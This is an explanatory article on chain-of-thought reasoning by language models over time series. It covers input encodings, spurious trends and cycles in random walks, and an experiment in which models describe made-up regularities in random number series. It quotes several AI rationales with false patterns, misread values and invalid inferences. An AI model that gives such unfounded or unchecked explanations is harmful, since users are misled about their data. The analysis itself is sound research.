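# Chain-of-thought reasoning over numerical time series: false patterns, misreadings and unreliable justifications

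## Time series and how language models reason about them

A time series is a sequence of numbers in time order, such as a share price at each day's close, a patient's heart rate every minute or the load on a server every hour. Analysts have long used statistical software to forecast such series and flag unusual readings. More recently, they have begun giving them to large language models, which can answer in words and take account of background information that isn't in the numbers. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Time Series Reasoning Requires Rethinking Model Design, Tasks Formulation, and Evaluation*, counted 7 papers on the subject in 2023, 69 in 2024 and more than 580 in 2025. A model asked why a price fell, or whether a server needs attention, will usually give step-by-step reasons along with its answer, and those reasons can be wrong in several ways.

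### The parts of a series

Suppose a server logs its load, as a percentage of capacity, for ten hours:

41, 43, 40, 44, 42, 71, 43, 41, 44, 42

The level is the value a series stays near, here about 42. A trend is a sustained rise or fall in the level. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as a rush hour every weekday morning. These ten readings show no trend, and ten hours are too few to reveal a daily cycle even if the server has one. A peak is a point higher than its neighbors, and the highest here is the 71 in hour 6. A trough is a point lower than its neighbors, and the lowest here is the 40 in hour 3.

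Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. For this series it is about 76, but without the 71 it would be 1.7. A reading that far from the rest is an anomaly, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether it signals a fault or, say, a backup that runs in hour 6.

Analysts commonly treat each value in a time series as the sum of a trend (including level), a seasonal component and a remainder. *ChatTS* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly finer scheme of trend, periodicity, noise and local fluctuation, with 19 types of local fluctuation alone. It generates artificial series from these components, so the correct description of each series is known in advance. Real data rarely come with a known correct description, and some everyday descriptions can't be judged right or wrong without a definition. *TimeOmni-1* (Guan, Meng and colleagues,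 2025) found that questions in an older dataset asked whether volatility was high, moderate or low without giving thresholds, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

Two purely random series serve as reference points. White noise scatters independently around a fixed mean μ:

xₜ = μ + εₜ

A random walk adds each random step to the previous value:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

In both formulas, εₜ is an independent random draw with mean zero and constant variance. In white noise, a high draw raises only one reading, while in a random walk it raises every later reading as well. The latest value of a random walk therefore helps predict the next value, but the past steps do not help predict whether the next step will go up or down.

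### How the numbers reach the model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of input text produced by software called a tokenizer. Developers mostly give the model a time series as digits in the prompt, as a plotted image, or through a numerical encoder.

The simplest method is to type the digits into the prompt. The server log can be entered exactly as it appears above, with every value preserved. But most tokenizers split text according to which strings were common in their training data, regardless of place value. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 42235630, which the GPT-3 tokenizer split into 422, 35 and 630. Changing a single digit could produce an entirely different split. To avoid this, Gruver and colleagues put a space between digits, so that the server log would begin "4 1 , 4 3 , 4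 0". They also fixed the number of decimal places and dropped the decimal point. At two places, 0.123 becomes "1 2", which loses the final 3. The extra spaces made forecasts worse with LLaMA-2, which already treated each digit as its own token.

Writing a series as digits also obscures its overall shape. The 71 doesn't stand out in the string, so the model has to find it by comparing entries. Long series also produce very long strings. In *OpenTSLM* (2025), a study of medical time series, a ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 channels took up 80,000 tokens, and fine-tuning on such inputs needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

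A plotted image has roughly the opposite strengths. Software draws the series as a line chart and passes the picture to a model that accepts images. The server log becomes a jagged line along the bottom of the chart with an obvious spike in hour 6. But readings of 43 and 44 are now separated by only about 3 percent of the series' range, which is a few pixels in a small picture. The axis labels preserve the units, but image resolution limits how exactly a model can recover any one value. Xie and colleagues add that vision models struggle to separate several series drawn in the same chart.

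A time series can also be converted into an image other than a line chart. In *TimeOmni-VL*, Guan, Pan and colleagues (2026) fold the series into a grid in which each column holds one period and the shade of each cell encodes a value. With a period of five hours, the server log would fill two columns of five cells, with one extreme cell at the top of the second column. They found that earlier converters could permanently lose information at this stage. A sharp spike could overflow the range of valid pixel values, and a long series could contain more time steps than the image had pixels, so that detail disappeared when the software shrank the grid to fit. Their converter compresses extreme values smoothly and reserves at least one pixel per time step.

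A numerical encoder is a neural network that turns stretches of the series into vectors in the same internal format as the language model's tokens. Developers train it together with the language model, or take one already trained for forecasting and fit a connecting layer. The ChatTS encoder first rescales each series so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, then cuts it into fixed-length patches. With patches of five readings, the server log becomes:

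0.03, 0.10, 0.00, 0.13, 0.06 and 1.00, 0.10, 0.03, 0.13, 0.06

Each patch becomes one vector, so the model receives only two vectors for the whole log, which shortens the input. On one set of 525 questions, Xie and colleagues counted 1.3 million input tokens with the series written as digits and about 80,000 with the encoder.

Rescaling removes the unit of measurement, so a series running 4.1, 4.3, 4.0 and so on, one tenth of the server log throughout, would yield exactly the same patches. ChatTS therefore writes the offset and the scaling factor, here 40 and 31, into the text of the prompt, and the model can in principle recover the peak as 1.00 × 31 + 40 = 71. OpenTSLM does something similar with the mean and standard deviation; the example in its paper is a day of heart-rate data with "mean=61 and std=12". Either way, the model has to combine a vector with a number in the text to get a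 reading that the digit form would have contained. The encoder also makes the model's statements harder for people to check. Kong and colleagues point out that no human can read the vectors the model works from, which makes it difficult to trace a statement back to particular inputs.

Some systems round each value to one of a fixed set of symbols, which loses precision. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) show their model each series as both an ordinary line plot that keeps the units and a rescaled image that brings out repeating structure. No single form has become standard, and measured accuracy depends on which one a system uses.

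### Reasoning in steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. The visible reasons are also known as a rationale. Guan, Meng and colleagues define time-series reasoning in these terms. Given a series X and some context C, such as the question and background facts, the model produces a rationale R and then an answer y:

p(R, y | X, C) = p(R | X, C) · p(y | R, X, C)

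The first factor is the probability of writing that rationale, and the second is the probability of that answer given both X and the rationale. The formula doesn't require the answer to depend on the rationale, so a rationale can accompany an answer without having caused it.

*A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods by the structure of their reasoning. Direct methods go from input to answer in one step. Linear chains take several steps, each building on the last. Branching methods explore several hypotheses, then revise, combine or discard them. Most of the rationales studied in detail are linear chains, in which an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion.

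A user can prompt a model to write such steps, perhaps with a template that lists what to examine and in what order. The model can also be trained to reason, which, unlike prompting, changes its parameters. Training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example rationales. It may continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

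The source of the training examples and the basis for the reward both matter. For OpenTSLM, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o plots with the correct answers, asked it for rationales leading to those answers, and trained smaller models on the resulting texts. They acknowledge that GPT-4o did poorly on the same plots when it had to find the answer itself, so there is little reason to assume that its rationales described the evidence accurately. TimeOmni-1 learned from 2,339 more carefully vetted examples. A language model wrote many of them from human-designed templates, and human experts supplied reasoning for solvable questions that it got wrong. In the reinforcement learning stage, TimeOmni-1 was rewarded for using the required format and for a correct choice or a close forecast. The published reward has no term for whether the numbers quoted in the reasoning are right.

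### Tasks and systems

The usual tasks build on one another, and the server log can illustrate all of them. A model may describe the series in words (steady at about 42 percent, with one spike), answer a specific question such as when the peak occurred, detect anomalies by judging whether any reading is abnormal, forecast the next values, or recommend what the operator should do. *Time-MQA* (2025) treats nearly all of these tasks as question answering, with questions ranging from "Forecast the next 5 values" to "Why did the temperature drop abruptly at hour 10?" The second question is much harder than it looks because the cause may not be in the series.

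Benchmarks classify time series tasks in different ways. *TSRBench* (2026) sorts 4,125 test items into perception, reasoning, prediction and decision-making. *LLaTiSA* (2026) ranks tasks by difficulty, from looking up single values, through recognizing patterns and interpreting them with domain knowledge, to prediction. It argues for this ranking on the grounds that current models attempt the upper levels while still failing at the lowest one. If a model misreads the values in a series, a recommendation based on them is unlikely to be sound.

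Five specialized systems come up repeatedly in this research:

- ChatTS joins a numerical encoder to Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, and learns entirely from artificial series.
- Time-MQA takes series as digits and adapts open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using a large collection of questions and answers.
- OpenTSLM is a family of small models, from 270 million to 3 billion parameters, that use numerical encoders to interpret medical and motion-sensor data.
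- TimeOmni-1 takes series as digits and adds both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.
- TimeOmni-VL uses the folded-grid image described above and builds on BAGEL-7B, a model that can both interpret and produce images.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading general-purpose models of late 2026, so a weakness found in one of them may not appear in the larger ones.

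### Three errors in one rationale

Models' rationales can contain simple errors that are easy to overlook. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) reproduce two examples from TimeOmni-1 in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* In one, the model correctly worked out that two series had ranges of 14 and about 7.29, then concluded that the second range was larger. In the other, it placed a peak of 3.2724 at position 72, where the actual value was 0.2344.

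The following example is invented, and puts errors of this sort alongside a false pattern. An operator's rule is to add capacity if the load stays above 60 percent for three hours in a row. A model receives the ten-hour server log and has to decide whether the rule applies. It writes:

"The load climbs steadily over the ten hours and peaks at 71 percent in hour 8. Exactly one reading is above 60 percent, and the rule requires three in a row, so the condition is met and capacity should be added."

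| Statement | Error | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The load climbs steadily over the ten hours." | False pattern | The load falls in five of the nine hourly steps and ends at 42, one point above where it began. |
| "It reaches its peak of 71 percent in hour 8." | Misread value | The 71 is in hour 6. The reading for hour 8 is 41. |
| "Exactly one reading is above 60 percent, and the rule requires three in a row, so the condition is met." | Invalid inference | Both premises are true, and they imply that the condition is not met. |

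A reader would catch each of these errors differently. The reader would have to look at the readings together to expose the false pattern, since no single entry refutes a claim about the whole series. Looking up one or two entries is enough to catch the misread value. The reader can find the invalid inference in the text without checking the log, and it would still be invalid if the trend and the hour of the peak were corrected. The recommendation agrees with the reasoning that precedes it, so a check that compared only the model's conclusion with its final answer would find no problem.

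## How chance produces apparent trends, cycles and peaks

The invented rationale about the server log described a steady climb that is plainly not in the numbers. Such a claim is harder to judge when the numbers do rise. Anyone can check "The load rose from 50 to 54" against the recorded values. "The load is trending upward" usually means something more, that whatever produces the values tends to push them up and will probably keep doing so. In *The Mysteries of Trend*, Phillips (2010) complains that senior economic officials talk about "current trends" continuing without making clear which trend line they mean, or whether it is based on the last three, five or ten points.

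To judge the stronger claim, an analyst estimates how often a process without the pattern would produce something at least as striking. That process is called the null model, and the probability is the p-value. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation. Many analysts use a threshold of 5 percent, which gives a false alarm in about one of every 20 patternless series. The comparison is fair only if the null model resembles the real series in other respects, especially in how strongly each value depends on the one before. The comparison must also account for every pattern the analyst would have reported, not just the one found.

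### Twelve coin tosses

Start at 50 and toss a fair coin twelve times, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. One possible result is:

51, 52, 51, 52, 53, 54, 53, 54, 53, 54, 55, 54

On a chart this looks like a climb with a few small dips. Linear regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error, gives a rise of 0.31 per toss, and the line accounts for 75 percent of the variance (an R² of 0.75). The usual test divides the slope by its standard error, an estimate of how much the slope would vary between samples. Here the standard error is 0.056, so the ratio, t, is about 5.5. If the test were valid, chance would produce a t that far from zero only about once in 4,000 series.

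But a fair coin did produce this series. Eight of the twelve tosses came up heads, and the probability of eight or more is:

(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 19.4%

An analyst who would also have reported a fall should count eight or more tails as well, which doubles the probability to 39 percent.

The regression test is misleading because its formula for the standard error assumes that the errors around the line are independent. They aren't independent here, because the running total is a random walk. One lucky toss raises every later total, and the formula treats each of those totals as new evidence. We can calculate the correct standard error from the tosses. Each toss shifts the fitted slope by a fixed amount, from nothing for the first toss to 0.126 for the seventh. Squaring the twelve amounts and adding them gives a variance of 0.101, or a standard deviation of 0.32. A slope of 0.31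 is therefore an ordinary result for a fair coin, and the naive standard error was too small by a factor of nearly six.

Analyzing the steps instead of the totals is an easier way to reach the same conclusion. The average step is +0.33 with a standard error of 0.28, so t is only 1.2. A careful answer would be: "The value ended four units higher, with eight rises and four falls. A fair coin gives at least eight heads in twelve flips about one time in five, so these steps don't establish an upward tendency."

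### Spurious regression

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The two fell together, with a correlation of 0.95. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless, even though the standard formula gave odds of many millions to one against it arising by chance.

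To find out how such correlations arise, Yule generated three types of independent series, each ten values long, and correlated 600 pairs of each type. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32 for purely random values and 0.51 for random walks. In the third type, a rise tended to follow a rise, and more than a third of the correlations were above 0.9 or below −0.9. His explanation was that short stretches of these series slope up or down. If a stretch starts above its own average, it has to spend time below that average later, so it tends to slope down. Any two sloping stretches will then correlate, whatever produced them.

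Yule concluded that plain random walks "do not tend definitely to mislead" and blamed the third type. That was too lenient, at least for longer series and the usual significance test. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, regressed one random walk of 50 values on another, unrelated one, and repeated this 100 times. The test should have found a relationship in about 5 percent of cases, but found one in roughly three-quarters. They calculated that the threshold for t would have to be 11.2 instead of the usual 2. When they used the changes from one value to the next instead, false findings fell to 2 to 10 percent of their simulations.

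Longer series make matters worse, because the threshold for a "significant" correlation shrinks as the number of values grows, but the correlations between independent random walks stay as scattered as before. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, proved this for the continuous-time version of a random walk, and their result implies a standard deviation of about 0.49 at any length. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, show that correlations using only the ranking of the values, which some analysts prefer, fail too. Their limiting standard deviations are 0.47 for Spearman's version and 0.33 for Kendall's, while the conventional thresholds for significance at 2,000 values are 0.044 and 0.029 respectively.

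Xie and Zhu also rule out the ordinary permutation test, in which an analyst shuffles one series many times to see what correlations chance would give. Shuffling destroys the dependence between successive values, so the analyst compares a random walk with white noise.

The same thing happens when the explanatory variable is time, as in the coin example. Nelson and Kang report in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that fitting a straight line to a trendless random walk gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is. Many readers would take an R² of that size as decent evidence of a trend.

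The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard warning sign, compares each residual (the gap between a value and the fitted line) with the next one. It is near 2 when the errors are independent and near 0 when neighboring residuals are alike. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, it averaged 0.32. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, also found it valuable where standard F tests, which test the fit as a whole, distinguished trends from random walks poorly.

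For the coin series, however, the statistic is 2.3, which is no cause for concern. Over twelve values, the line accounts for most of the wandering, and the remainder looks like independent scatter. Passing this check therefore means little for a short series, and knowing how the values were produced matters more. Here the values contain a clue to that, because every step is exactly one unit, which independent scatter around a line would hardly ever produce.

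Granger and Newbold recommended working with changes whenever successive values are highly correlated, though they warned against treating this as a universal cure. They cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one other variable, with an adjusted R² of 0.99 using levels and −0.03 using changes (adjusting for the number of variables can push R² below zero). Another option is a test built for dependent errors. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, show that one such test can control false alarms, provided the analyst takes the threshold from the right distribution and the number of explanatory variables stays fixed.

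### Cycles that come from averaging

Analysts often smooth a noisy series with a moving average, in which each point is the mean of, say, ten successive values. Neighboring points then share nine of their ten values, so they have a correlation of 0.9 even if the original values are independent. The correlation falls to 0.8 for points two apart and reaches zero for points ten apart. Because nearby points tend to have similar values, the smoothed line rises and falls in waves.

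In a Russian paper of 1927, the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed how convincing these waves can be. In the revised English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), he took the last digits of winning numbers in a government lottery loan, added them up ten at a time, and plotted a stretch of the results beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two lines look very similar. He chose the stretch and the scale, so the plot alone isn't strong evidence, but he also measured the waves. After a second round of summing, and with small ripples left out, the standard deviation of the lengths of the rises and falls was 48.6 percent of their mean. For 93 real business cycles in 12 countries, the figure was 47.0 percent.

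Some of the waves were regular enough to pass for a true cycle. In one section of 240 values, Slutzky found a rhythm that held for six periods. Each rhythm eventually broke down and another replaced it, sometimes abruptly. Someone who saw only the regular section could reasonably have predicted a seventh wave.

*Chancing an interpretation* (Barnett, 2006) distinguishes a "real" from a "statistical" reading of Slutsky's work. Averaging can happen in the world, as in Slutsky's own example of a harvest that depends on many days of rain. Good and bad spells then really do persist, but they have no fixed period, and the date of the next peak is not set. Averaging can also happen in the software that prepares a chart, in which case the waves are an artifact and are absent from the underlying process. A careful answer about a cycle would mention any smoothing and check whether the period seen in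 the first half of the data also appears in the second.

Subtracting a trend can also create a cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that fitting a line to a random walk and subtracting it leaves a series that looks strongly cyclical, with a dominant period of 0.83 of the sample length. Five years of data would suggest a cycle of about four years, and ten years of data from the same process would suggest one of about eight. An analyst can test for this by changing the sample length, because a real cycle would keep its period.

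### How many peaks to expect, and where

Noise contains many peaks. For any three successive values of independent noise from a continuous distribution, where ties don't occur, the six possible orderings are equally likely. The middle value is the largest in two of them, so any interior point has a one-in-three chance of being a peak. A series of 30 points has 28 interior points, so it has about nine peaks on average (28/3 = 9.3) and about as many troughs. The number of peaks is usually between 7 and 11. These results don't depend on the shape of the distribution.

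A statement such as "the series shows repeated peaks, roughly every three readings" may therefore be an accurate description of white noise. The peaks are real and their positions may be right, but it would be a mistake to infer a cycle from them or to look for a separate cause behind each one. In a random walk whose steps are equally likely to go up or down, a peak needs a rise followed by a fall, which has a probability of one in four, so a series of 30 points has about seven peaks on average.

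The highest point of a whole series is also less informative than it seems. In white noise it is equally likely to fall anywhere, but in a random walk it tends to fall near one of the ends. For the maximum to come at step k out of n, the first k steps must finish at their highest level and the remaining n − k steps must never go above where they start. The first probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k and the second to 1/√(n − k). Their product is smallest in the middle of the series and largest at the edges. For a long walk, the probability that the maximum occurs within the first fraction x of the series is:

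(2/π) · arcsin(√x)

This is known as an arcsine law. The maximum falls in the first tenth of the series about 20 percent of the time, in the last tenth equally often, and in the central tenth only 6 percent of the time. The lowest point follows the same law. Short series behave similarly. If we count the starting value and allow ties, a twelve-toss coin walk has its highest value at the start or the end 42 percent of the time. Yule's calculations for ten-value random walks are consistent with this, since the first and last values lie furthest from the sample average and the middle ones lie closest.

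Chance therefore often produces prices that fit one of two familiar descriptions: "just reached a new high" or "peaked early and has declined ever since." Either description can be accurate about the past without showing that the underlying process has changed or where the price will go next.

### Searching through many patterns

Each of these calculations concerns a single pattern chosen in advance, but someone who asks for "anything notable" in a series is asking for a search across many patterns. If an analyst checks a patternless series for 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Looking for each of ChatTS's 19 types of local fluctuation in ten separate windows makes 190 checks. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85 percent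 if the checks were independent.

The simplest correction for multiple checks divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. With 20 checks and an overall error rate of 5 percent, each check needs a p-value below 0.25 percent. The number of checks is hard to know, because someone who notices three rises in a row on a chart has also implicitly checked for falls, plateaus and spikes, and for patterns starting on other dates. New data avoid this problem. A trend spotted in the first six months can be tested fairly on the next six, as long as the claim is fixed beforehand.

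Stricter thresholds don't help much when the null model is wrong. For 50 values, a p-value of 0.25 percent corresponds to a t of about 3.2, but 53 of the 100 unrelated pairs in Granger and Newbold's first experiment had a t above 4. Their rate of false findings also rose from 76 percent with one irrelevant random walk as an explanatory variable to 96 percent with five, although the test they used allows for the number of variables. Phillips and colleagues prove that the more robust test also fails if the number of explanatory variables keeps growing with the length of the series. They point out that this matters for machine-learning methods that search through many candidates.

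### Weak trends in short series

People are quick to see order in random numbers, and later experiments show that language models are too, so some suspicion of apparent trends is healthy. But always answering "no trend" would also lead to errors, because a real trend can be too weak to stand out.

Suppose a server's load rises by an average of 0.1 per reading, with independent noise of known standard deviation 1 around that trend. Over twelve readings the trend adds 1.1, about the size of a typical random fluctuation. The standard error of the slope is 1/√143, or 0.084. The ordinary regression test is valid here because the errors are independent, but at the 5 percent level it detects the trend only 22 percent of the time.

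Accepting a 20 percent false-alarm rate would raise detection of real trends to 47 percent. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which can't be determined from statistics alone. Several false alarms may be acceptable for warnings about a failing disk but not for orders of expensive new hardware. More data improve both rates. With 24 readings, the same test at the 5 percent level finds the trend 92 percent of the time.

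"Not significant" therefore doesn't mean "flat." If the estimated slope were 0.10, a careful answer would be: "The best estimate is a rise of 0.10 per reading, but anything from −0.06 to 0.26 is plausible. Twelve readings are too few to distinguish a flat load from a moderate rise, but adding another twelve would probably be enough."

### Random walks with drift

A series can also be a random walk and have a genuine upward tendency. Adding a constant δ, the drift, to each step gives:

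xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + δ + εₜ

The natural estimate of δ is the average step. The intermediate values cancel when the steps are added, so the estimate depends only on the first value, the last value and the number of steps. A climb that looks smooth on a chart therefore provides no further evidence about δ.

For the coin series, the estimated drift is 4/12, or 0.33, with a plausible range of about −0.23 to 0.90. That range includes both 0, the drift of a fair coin, and 0.4, the drift of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, so the twelve values can't rule out either coin. The biased coin would produce eight or more heads in twelve tosses 72 percent of the time.

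Drift in a random walk is far harder to detect than a trend of the same size with independent noise around it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 per reading at the 5 percent level, an analyst needs about 21 readings if the noise is independent, but about 780 if the series is a random walk with steps of about one unit.

The two models also give forecasts with very different uncertainty, though the central values are close. Extending the fitted line ten steps beyond the end of the coin series gives 57.8, with a naive standard error of 1.1. A random walk with the estimated drift gives 57.3, but its standard error is about 4.3 once it includes the uncertainty in the drift. If the fitted-line model is right, a value above the line should soon fall back toward it, which the random walk gives no reason to expect.

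Real data often don't show which model is right. Rudebusch (1990), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, examined unit root tests, which analysts use to decide whether a series behaves like a random walk. For many macroeconomic series, the tests couldn't separate rival models that differed greatly in how long the effects of a shock should last. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, describe a long-running debate over whether share prices follow a random walk. They favor a pragmatic view in which markets behave like a random walk with drift in some periods and depart from it in others.

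A careful answer about a rising share price could state how much the price rose over the period, give the average step with its range of uncertainty, and add that a random walk with little or no drift could have produced the same rise. If that range lies entirely above zero, and the analyst didn't choose the share or the dates because of the rise, it is reasonable to report an upward drift over that period, though the next step could easily be down.

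## Patterns reported in random numbers

Random numbers often contain climbs, runs and peaks that a careful analyst would not try to explain. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would also avoid explaining them. "Idola Tribus" is Francis Bacon's term for the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is. Five models had to describe the regularity in hundreds of short number series. In most of their answers about the random series, they described rules that the numbers contradict.

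### When a pattern is false

Some rule fits any short series, so finding one proves little. Ishikawa and colleagues used this random series while preparing their experiment:

2, 33, 9, 25, 51

A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, which is enough to pass through any five points. If we count positions from n = 0, the one for this series is:

xₙ = 2 + 31n − 55·n(n−1)/2 + 95·n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − 125·n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24

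It reproduces all five values and gives −68 as the sixth, although the random generator produced only integers from 1 to 99. A polynomial of degree five could also fit the five values and give any number as the sixth.

A model therefore reports a false pattern when the numbers contradict the rule it states, or when it presents a rule as a finding even though the rule fits only because it has enough adjustable parts to fit almost anything.

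GPT-4.1 made the first kind of error on this series, writing that it "alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24". The first two steps are +31 and −24, but the third is +16. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a rule that fits all five values, but only by taking the first two, 2 and 33, as given and adding a special clause for the fifth. Under this rule, each later term is the square of 2n − 3 (counting from n = 1 this time), plus two if n is odd and at least five, which gives 9, 25 and 51.

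Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, use a measure from cognitive science that helps to draw the line:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | rule)

The second probability is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. A rule is a better explanation than chance only if it takes fewer bits to write down than the data. Five integers from 1 to 99 carry about 33 bits, and the five coefficients of the polynomial take at least as many. The two copied values in Gemini's rule take 13 bits, which leaves 20 for the formula and the exception. The count depends on the language the rule is written in, so the measure is rough for very short series. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning, applies the same preference for simplicity and classes a rule that works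 but is needlessly complicated as "inferior".

### The experiment with 724 series

Ishikawa and colleagues generated 724 integer series in eight categories. Arithmetic series add the same amount at each step, geometric series multiply by the same factor, and difference series add an amount that grows steadily. Three near-regular categories contain series of these types with a single term changed by 1. One random category draws integers from 1 to 99, and the other adds a random amount from 1 to 10 at each step, so the series always rises.

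Each model received five values and the request "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". The researchers chose five because a cubic polynomial fits any four numbers, and six or more would make the randomness easier to see.

The researchers tested five models available by the spring of 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Of these, o3, o4-mini and Gemini reason in steps before answering. The researchers then had o3 grade all 3,620 answers. An answer succeeded if nothing in the series contradicted it. For series outside the three regular categories, an answer that called the series random also succeeded.

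| Category (percent of answers accepted) | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Difference | 36 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 93 |
| Near-arithmetic | 16 | 52 | 57 | 63 | 21 |
| Near-geometric | 11 | 56 | 26 | 65 | 12 |
| Near-difference | 4 | 64 | 64 | 70 | 7 |
| Random, always rising | 7 | 66 | 56 | 44 | 4 |
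| Random | 8 | 52 | 43 | 31 | 0 |

The models that reason in steps did much better on the irregular series, but even o3 failed on almost half of the random ones. Some of the failed ideas from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

The success rates also overstate how cautious the models were. Only 28 of o3's 52 accepted answers on random series described the series as random. The other 24 gave a rule, so o3 reported some regularity in 72 of the 100 series.

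One of those accepted rules was o3's description of 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 as two alternating arithmetic progressions, with the odd positions falling by 27 and the even positions rising by 24. This is accurate, but any two numbers form an arithmetic progression, so the 24 and the 48 are not evidence of a pattern. Only the equal spacing of 86, 59 and 32 is surprising. Three random integers from 1 to 99 are equally spaced about once in 200 tries, so a set of 100 random series has a 40 percent chance of including at least one with equally spaced numbers in its odd positions.

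Some accepted answers gave no information about the series. For the near-arithmetic series 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, Gemini wrote that each term adds an amount from "a repeating four-step cycle", and Ishikawa and colleagues marked the answer correct. Five numbers have only four steps between them, so any five numbers fit this description.

The near-regular series are the closest of the eight categories to real measurements, which usually combine a regularity with some error. The models often described the regularity and left out the exception. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 wrote that "every new element" comes from adding eight, but the last step is seven. If these were sensor readings, it would be a good description to say that they rise by about eight per step. Gemini did better with 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, saying that the series generally follows powers of −5 but that the fifth term is one too high.

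A model can also treat an exception as part of a more complicated rule. For 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, o4-mini proposed a cycle of adding 8, then 9, then 7. The researchers had made the series by adding 8 each time and raising one term by 1. Both explanations fit all five values, but the next value would be 47 under the cycle and 46 under the simple rule, so one more number would have helped to decide between them.

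### Permission to answer "random"

The request to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one. People who set number puzzles almost always have a rule in mind, so a model that invents one may simply be going along with the question. Psychologists use similar instructions deliberately. In *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2018) told some of their 223 participants to look for patterns in random coin tosses before guessing the next toss, and expected this to make them see more patterns.

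Ishikawa and colleagues tested the objection with a second prompt, which added that a model finding no significant regularity "may respond that it is a random series". On the random series, the average share of answers calling the series random rose from 12.8 to 75.8 percent. It rose from 5 to 83 percent for GPT-4.1, from 28 to 87 for o3, from 14 to 93 for o4-mini and from 0 to 86 for Llama 3.3, but only from 17 to 30 for Gemini.

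For four of the five models, then, the wording of the first prompt explains most of the failures on fully random series. It doesn't explain Gemini's, since Gemini still described a pattern in 70 percent of them. Permission to answer "random" also helped less with the random series that always rise, where only 36.4 percent of answers said "random". And the first prompt never required a model to contradict the numbers. In 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, for example, a model that had to name a pattern could have said that every number after the first is odd.

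When allowed to call a series random, o4-mini and o3 also described fewer near-difference series acceptably. o4-mini's success rate on these series rose from 64 to 86 percent, but 59 percent of its answers now called the series random. The scoring counts those answers as successes, even though a series such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 follows a clear rule with one term off by 1. If "random" answers are not counted as successes, the rate fell from 64 to 27 percent for o4-mini and from 64 to 51 percent for o3. The models had no such loss on the fully regular series, where average success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

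Neither prompt is neutral, since the first implies a rule and the second offers the option of not giving one. The researchers didn't try a neutral request such as "Describe this series". They suspect that models are under a general pressure to answer whatever they are asked, and training that rewards guessing would add to it. Many users ask questions that, like the first prompt, assume a pattern, such as why a share price is trending upward.

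### Did o3 know that its patterns were wrong?

When o3 graded its own answers on the 100 random series, it rejected 48 of them. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that it generated false patterns even where "it itself recognized them as incorrect", but their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion.

When o3 graded the answers, its prompt described how each series had been generated, which showed that the numbers were random. The prompt also included the rule to be assessed and a list of four possible verdicts, one of which was "Incorrect explanation". The model had none of this help when it wrote the answers.

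The result does suggest that o3 could have caught many of its errors. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, it proposed reversing the digits of each term and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. Reversing 54 gives 45, and adding 29 gives 74. But reversing 74 gives 47, and subtracting 29 gives 18, not 24, so the rule fails at the second step. It is unclear from o3's one-sentence answers whether it didn't check the rule or checked it and answered anyway.

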